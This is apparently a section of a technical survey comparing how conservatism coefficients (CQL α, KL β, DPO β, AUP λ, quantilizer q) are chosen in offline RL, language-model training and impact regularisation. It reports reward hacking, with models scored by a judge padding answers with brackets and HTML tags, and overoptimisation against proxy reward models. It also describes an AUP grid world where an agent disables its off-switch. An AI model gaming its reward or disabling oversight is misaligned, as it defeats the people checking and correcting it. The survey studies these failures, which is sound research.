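*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) controls conservatism with a whole number, N. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes N treatments, and a critic picks one. With N = 1 the result is imitation, and a larger N gives the critic more influence. A clinician can understand this limit without knowing the reward scale. If the imitation model gives a treatment a 1 percent probability, that treatment appears among ten proposals less than 10 percent of the time, however highly the critic values it. The study estimates the policy's value with FQE and a doubly robust method, so choosing N by those estimates would bring back the problems these estimators have with less familiar actions.

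Other projects start with a conventional value. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), which concerns health insurers' approval of treatments, used CQL with a default α of 1 and also tried 0.1 and 0.5. That range is narrow compared with the spread of tuned values across D4RL logs, and it includes no value more conservative than the default.

A patient simulator allows a closer check than records do. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* tested offline-trained agents on simulated diabetes patients and also evaluated them with FQE, using 50 training runs for each combination of algorithm and dataset. Comparing the two evaluations can show whether FQE's estimates match simulated outcomes, but not whether the simulator matches real patients.

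### Holding buses at stops

Buses on a busy route tend to bunch because a late bus has more passengers to pick up and falls further behind. Operators can counter this by briefly holding a bus that runs too close to the one ahead. In *From Observation to Intervention*, the October 2026 bus-control paper, a policy that learned by trial and error in simulation ran irregular service and held buses too much for about 40 mornings before it performed well. The researchers therefore wanted to train the policy and choose its hyperparameters using only data from past trips.

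The logs contained no holds, so when a bus took longer than usual to reach the next stop, the researchers recorded the delay as though the operator had held the bus. A setting called η determines how long a delay must be to count as the maximum hold. η isn't a conservatism coefficient, and the algorithm has no penalty for departing from the data. The study is still relevant to choosing a conservatism coefficient because it tests a very simple selection rule, which ranks the policies by their own critics' average values at the end of training.

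The rule worked fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the critic values and the average return over 100 simulated mornings. For the five policies with the highest critic values, the standard deviation of the time between buses ranged from 98 to 125 seconds, compared with 96 seconds for the best policy of all. Four of the five gave more regular service than policies trained online, for the same amount of holding.

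However, the correlation mostly reflects an easy distinction between two clusters of policies, one with very low returns and another with returns mostly between −0.25 and −0.18. Critic values clearly separated the clusters, but this doesn't show that they could rank the good policies. Among the top five, average holding times ranged from 15 to 44 seconds, a difference that passengers would notice.

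These results seem to contradict those of Tang and Wiens and of Paine and colleagues, who found the critics learned during training unreliable. The data may explain the difference. The artificial holds came from random travel delays and didn't depend on the spacing between buses, so the log contained many different holding times in similar situations. Few actions in such a log are unfamiliar, so the critics are less likely to overestimate returns. Here they underestimated them, which the researchers attribute to the log mostly recording poor service.

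In another experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers trained the same algorithm on data from a fixed holding rule, which always reacts to the same spacing in the same way. The resulting policy did worse than the rule. An algorithm with no conservatism would be expected to struggle on such narrow data, but the researchers tested the ranking by critic value only on the varied log. An operator who already holds buses by a fixed rule therefore can't assume the ranking would work.

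The researchers tested these policies only in a simulator, which they fitted to GPS records from a 43-stop route in Chengdu and also used to generate 50 mornings of training data. Training and test conditions therefore matched more closely than they would on a real route. For actual use, the paper suggests running each of the top few policies for a day and keeping the best. This would be a small online evaluation, and a poor policy would make passengers wait somewhat longer.

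### Building controls and athletic training

The initial coefficient matters less when a controller can keep learning after the offline stage. *Efficient and assured reinforcement learning-based building HVAC control with heterogeneous expert-guided training* applies CQL's penalty to past data from a building's heating and cooling system, citing CQL's smaller number of hyperparameters as a reason for choosing it. The resulting controller is used only to guide the training of another, so later training may correct some of its mistakes.

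*Adaptive training load optimization for sprinters via offline reinforcement learning* plans athletes' workouts using a CQL-style penalty weighted by α and a behavior constraint weighted by 0.5. A good value for α therefore depends on the constraint's weight as well as on the data.

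## Tuning KL penalties and impact penalties: the evidence compared

Developers of language models also use a coefficient to keep a policy near a reference. They start with a model that already writes fluently, then train a copy of it by reinforcement learning to earn higher scores. The policy π(y | x) gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x, and training maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

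KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π

Here r is the reward and π_ref is the starting model. A larger β makes the policy more conservative. The objective is the generic one for conservative offline RL, with the starting model in place of the behavior policy. The best policy under this objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the starting model gives one response a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and their rewards are 1.0 and 1.5. The best policy chooses the second response 94 percent of the time at β = 0.1, half the time at β = 0.23 and 15 percent of the time at β = 1. A suitable β scales with the rewards, as a suitable α does in CQL.

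Unlike an offline learner, the model usually generates new responses during training and gets a score for each. The main risk is that the score is wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer.

### Optimizing against a learned reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy trains too long against a learned reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, then trained language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score during training.

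The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

d(a − b log d)

which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The constant a barely changed with the size of the proxy, but b was smaller for larger proxies, so the peak was further out. Small changes in b matter a great deal. Lowering b from a/3 to a/4 would move the peak from a KL divergence of about 55 to about 400. The size of the language model made almost no difference to the location of the peak, at least for the two sizes tested.

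Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping earlier would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, widening the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy, which may have had some of the same effect as the penalty.

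If the KL penalty works like early stopping, choosing β means choosing how far to optimize. The proxy score can't guide that choice because it rises both before and after the gold score peaks.

### Sweeps on a fixed set of preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes closer to offline RL because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons and generates no new responses during training. It also skips the separate reward model. For each preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, it minimizes

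−log σ( β log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

where σ is the logistic function. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested seven values of β with DPO and two related losses, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged how often their summaries beat those in the dataset.

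As β fell, the win rate rose and then declined with all three losses. Runs with a small β often did best after only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline with the IPO loss. A good β therefore depends on the model, the loss and the length of training.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether quantities available during training could identify the better models. For a given model size, neither the training loss nor how accurately the model separated preferred from rejected responses had a clear relationship with the win rate. Training losses fail in a similar way in offline RL, but these researchers could compare their models much more easily, by generating summaries from every model and having GPT-4 judge them.

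### When the penalty helps

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without a KL penalty under three kinds of reward: a learned reward model, a small language model that judged answers to school mathematics problems, and a fixed rule that checked the final answers to such problems. They searched for the best penalty strength at each model size. The table gives win rates for the learned reward and true accuracy for the mathematics problems, in percent.

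| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

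The penalty helped when the policy could exploit flaws in the reward. Otherwise, it had no effect or made results worse. Without the penalty, models scored by the judge learned to fill their answers with brackets and HTML tags, which earned high scores.

The runs with the learned reward already stopped early, based on their win rate on the training prompts, and adding a penalty still improved them. This suggests that a penalty does more than imitate early stopping. However, part of the gain may come from searching over penalty strengths, since the runs without a penalty had no strength to tune.

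Ackermann and colleagues also tried periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy. On a summarization task, this raised a small model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. In theory, the best policy after several resets is the same as with a proportionally smaller β, but no value of β they tried matched the gain. The resets probably changed the course of training as well as the final trade-off.

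### Recipes that drop the term

Many recent methods for training models to reason use rewards that a program can check, such as whether a final answer is correct. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without a KL penalty, and Kimi among those that kept it for stability. DeepSeek-R1 used a β of only 0.001. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets β to zero on the grounds that the penalty can be harmful when the reward is exact.

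Some direct comparisons favor a weak KL penalty or none. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model averaged 53.97 percent on five mathematics benchmarks without the penalty and 53.37 percent with it. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with β = 0.04. The smaller value scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on three of four tasks and slightly lower on the fourth. The larger value also led to a long stretch of training in which the model wrote lengthy, often nonsensical responses, so a stronger penalty doesn't always make training steadier.

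*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports the opposite for a trillion-parameter model. Its reward improved steadily with the penalty, but without it the responses lost their variety and the reward eventually crashed. Training used separate software systems to generate responses and compute updates, and the probabilities they assigned drifted apart when there was no penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) recommends adding the penalty only if training shows signs of instability.

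Restraint can still be necessary when the reward is correct. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model until just before its score on a separate competition exam began to fall. They then continued training with different values of β, using the model at its peak as the reference. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, while 1.0 prevented it but also stopped further improvement. The training reward was correct and kept rising, but the model was learning solutions that worked on the training problems and didn't generalize.

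Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the direction of the KL divergence, which penalizes the policy for producing responses that are rare under the reference but hardly penalizes it for abandoning common ones. Suppose the reference uses ten solution methods equally often and the policy keeps only one. The divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, so at β = 0.001 the penalty subtracts only 0.0023 from the reward. Offline RL usually aims to concentrate on the best logged action, but a reasoning model may need the abandoned methods for new problems.

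### Why values of β are hard to compare

The same β can also have different effects in different software. Training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that one natural way to code it has no regularizing effect on average, whatever the coefficient. The code differentiates log(π/π_ref) on responses drawn from π. The average of that gradient is

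Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. A developer could sweep β with this code and conclude that conservatism makes no difference.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several working versions of the KL penalty at β = 0.1. The versions with unbiased gradients always did better than a common version with biased gradients. In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025), a coefficient of 0.1 was too small and lowered overall accuracy to 27.4 percent. However, that penalty compares two distributions that are both part of the method, so the number has little bearing on ordinary training.

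### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes actions that change an agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and the agent learns a critic Q_i for each. Its reward is then

R(s, a) − λ Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is meant to prevent side effects that the designer forgot to include in R, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room.

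In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five small grid worlds, with a default λ of 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary rewards. They scored side effects with a penalty the agent never saw. In one world, small values of λ let the agent push a crate irreversibly into a corner. Above λ = 1, the agent never reached its goal in any world. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equaled λ and the total reward was 1 − λ.

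In another world, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. The simplest version of AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, so no single λ gave the best outcome in both worlds. A better measure of impact solved this problem. A version that planned several steps ahead succeeded in all five worlds with λ at 0.67, because it could predict the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

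Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that one step may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. If only values between 0.8 and 0.95 were both safe and useful, steps of 0.25 down from 1.5 would skip them. They also describe a chemical plant where the penalty counts the mass of the waste but not its toxicity, a flaw that no λ corrects. A high λ shuts the plant down, and a lower one may favor a process that produces less waste but makes it more toxic.

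In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a much larger game in which an agent can disrupt growing patterns of cells. They tuned AUP's hyperparameters on one task and reused them on three others. AUP caused 28 percent as many side effects as PPO on the tuning task, and about 75, 63 and 39 percent as many on the others. It earned less reward than PPO on only one of the four tasks.

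One setting was therefore useful on several related tasks, but because λ wasn't tuned separately for each task, the results don't show how much better another value would have been. On the tuning task, the researchers also tried final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving as λ rose further. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust a similar coefficient during deployment, raising it after harm and lowering it after safe actions, which requires someone to observe the harm.

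### Quantilizers

Quantilizers have no comparable record of tuning. A quantilizer ranks actions from a trusted source, such as human demonstrations, by the stated reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the source, and with a smaller q it optimizes the stated reward harder. Quantilizers are described on the Alignment Forum as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

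Carey (2019) ran the closest thing to a sweep, a small experiment in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that tested values of q from 0.5 to 0.01 in three games with five seeds. Each game gave the agent a flawed reward and recorded the true one separately. In a version of Hopper that rewarded leaning forward, q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the true reward, while larger values barely helped. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, but they beat full optimization of the flawed reward in all three. In an earlier grid-world test, from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a quantilizer also earned much more true reward than ordinary Q-learning, but with high variance.

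If the stated reward never understates the true one, a quantilizer's expected true reward is guaranteed to be at least its expected stated reward minus k/q, where k bounds the average overstatement for the demonstrations. A designer would have to know k to choose q from this formula, and k depends on what the stated reward leaves out.

### The cases on four points

| Setting | Does the best value move? | Is the tuning signal the one the setting guards against? | Are trials available? | Is the true objective measured? |
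|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RL coefficients | yes, widely | largely, if estimates come from the same log | few or none | yes, in logged rewards |
| β with a learned reward | yes | yes for the proxy score, no for a separate judge | many | usually by a stand-in |
| β with checkable answers | yes | no, if developers use held-out problems | many | yes, for correctness |
| AUP's λ | yes, for the simplest version | no, if someone scores side effects | many in simulation | only in simulation |
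| A quantilizer's q | yes, in one small test | no, in that test | many in simulation | only in simulation |

The cases differ most clearly on the second point. Off-policy evaluation tends to favor weak conservatism, and a proxy reward favors it even more strongly. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy reward kept rising as the policy moved away from the initial policy, so a developer who chose β by the proxy score would choose the weakest penalty almost every time, even with unlimited trials. Those trials are useful only because a gold model, a judge or an answer key scores the policy separately.

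### The case for and against carrying the lesson across

The main similarity is that too little and too much conservatism can both hurt, and the best amount depends on factors a default value can't account for, such as the quality of the reward model or the delay before a side effect appears. DPO adds evidence from outside robotics that choosing a coefficient by training loss can fail. Some recipes succeed without a KL penalty, which also fits the offline results, since models that sample their own responses and receive correct rewards can correct overestimates.

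The comparison with offline RL is weaker when it comes to how hard tuning is. Language-model developers can test dozens of settings on held-out prompts at little risk, so they mostly avoid the shortage of trials that makes offline tuning difficult. Too much conservatism also has different effects. It pushes offline RL toward imitation, language-model training toward the starting model, and AUP toward inaction. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction isn't a safe fallback for an agent driving a car on a highway, so the offline finding that excessive conservatism is usually the less harmful error can't be assumed to hold in such cases.

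A misspecified objective adds a difficulty that standard offline RL experiments don't test. In those experiments, the logs record the same reward that researchers later use to score the policy, so the problem is limited coverage of states and actions, which broader data reduces. But if a robot's reward ignores vases, even a log with many broken vases records no penalty for breaking them. Keeping the policy close to the logged behavior helps only if whoever produced the log was careful around vases.

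*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that rare, extreme errors in the reward can defeat a KL penalty too. Suppose a worthless response has a one-in-a-million probability under the starting model but a mistaken reward of 10,000. Raising its probability to 1 percent adds 100 to the expected reward and only about 0.08 to the KL divergence, so β would have to exceed 1,200 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. At that strength, the penalty would also suppress nearly every real improvement of a few points. The D4RL sweeps can't show how often such errors occur, because they score each policy on the same reward recorded in the log.
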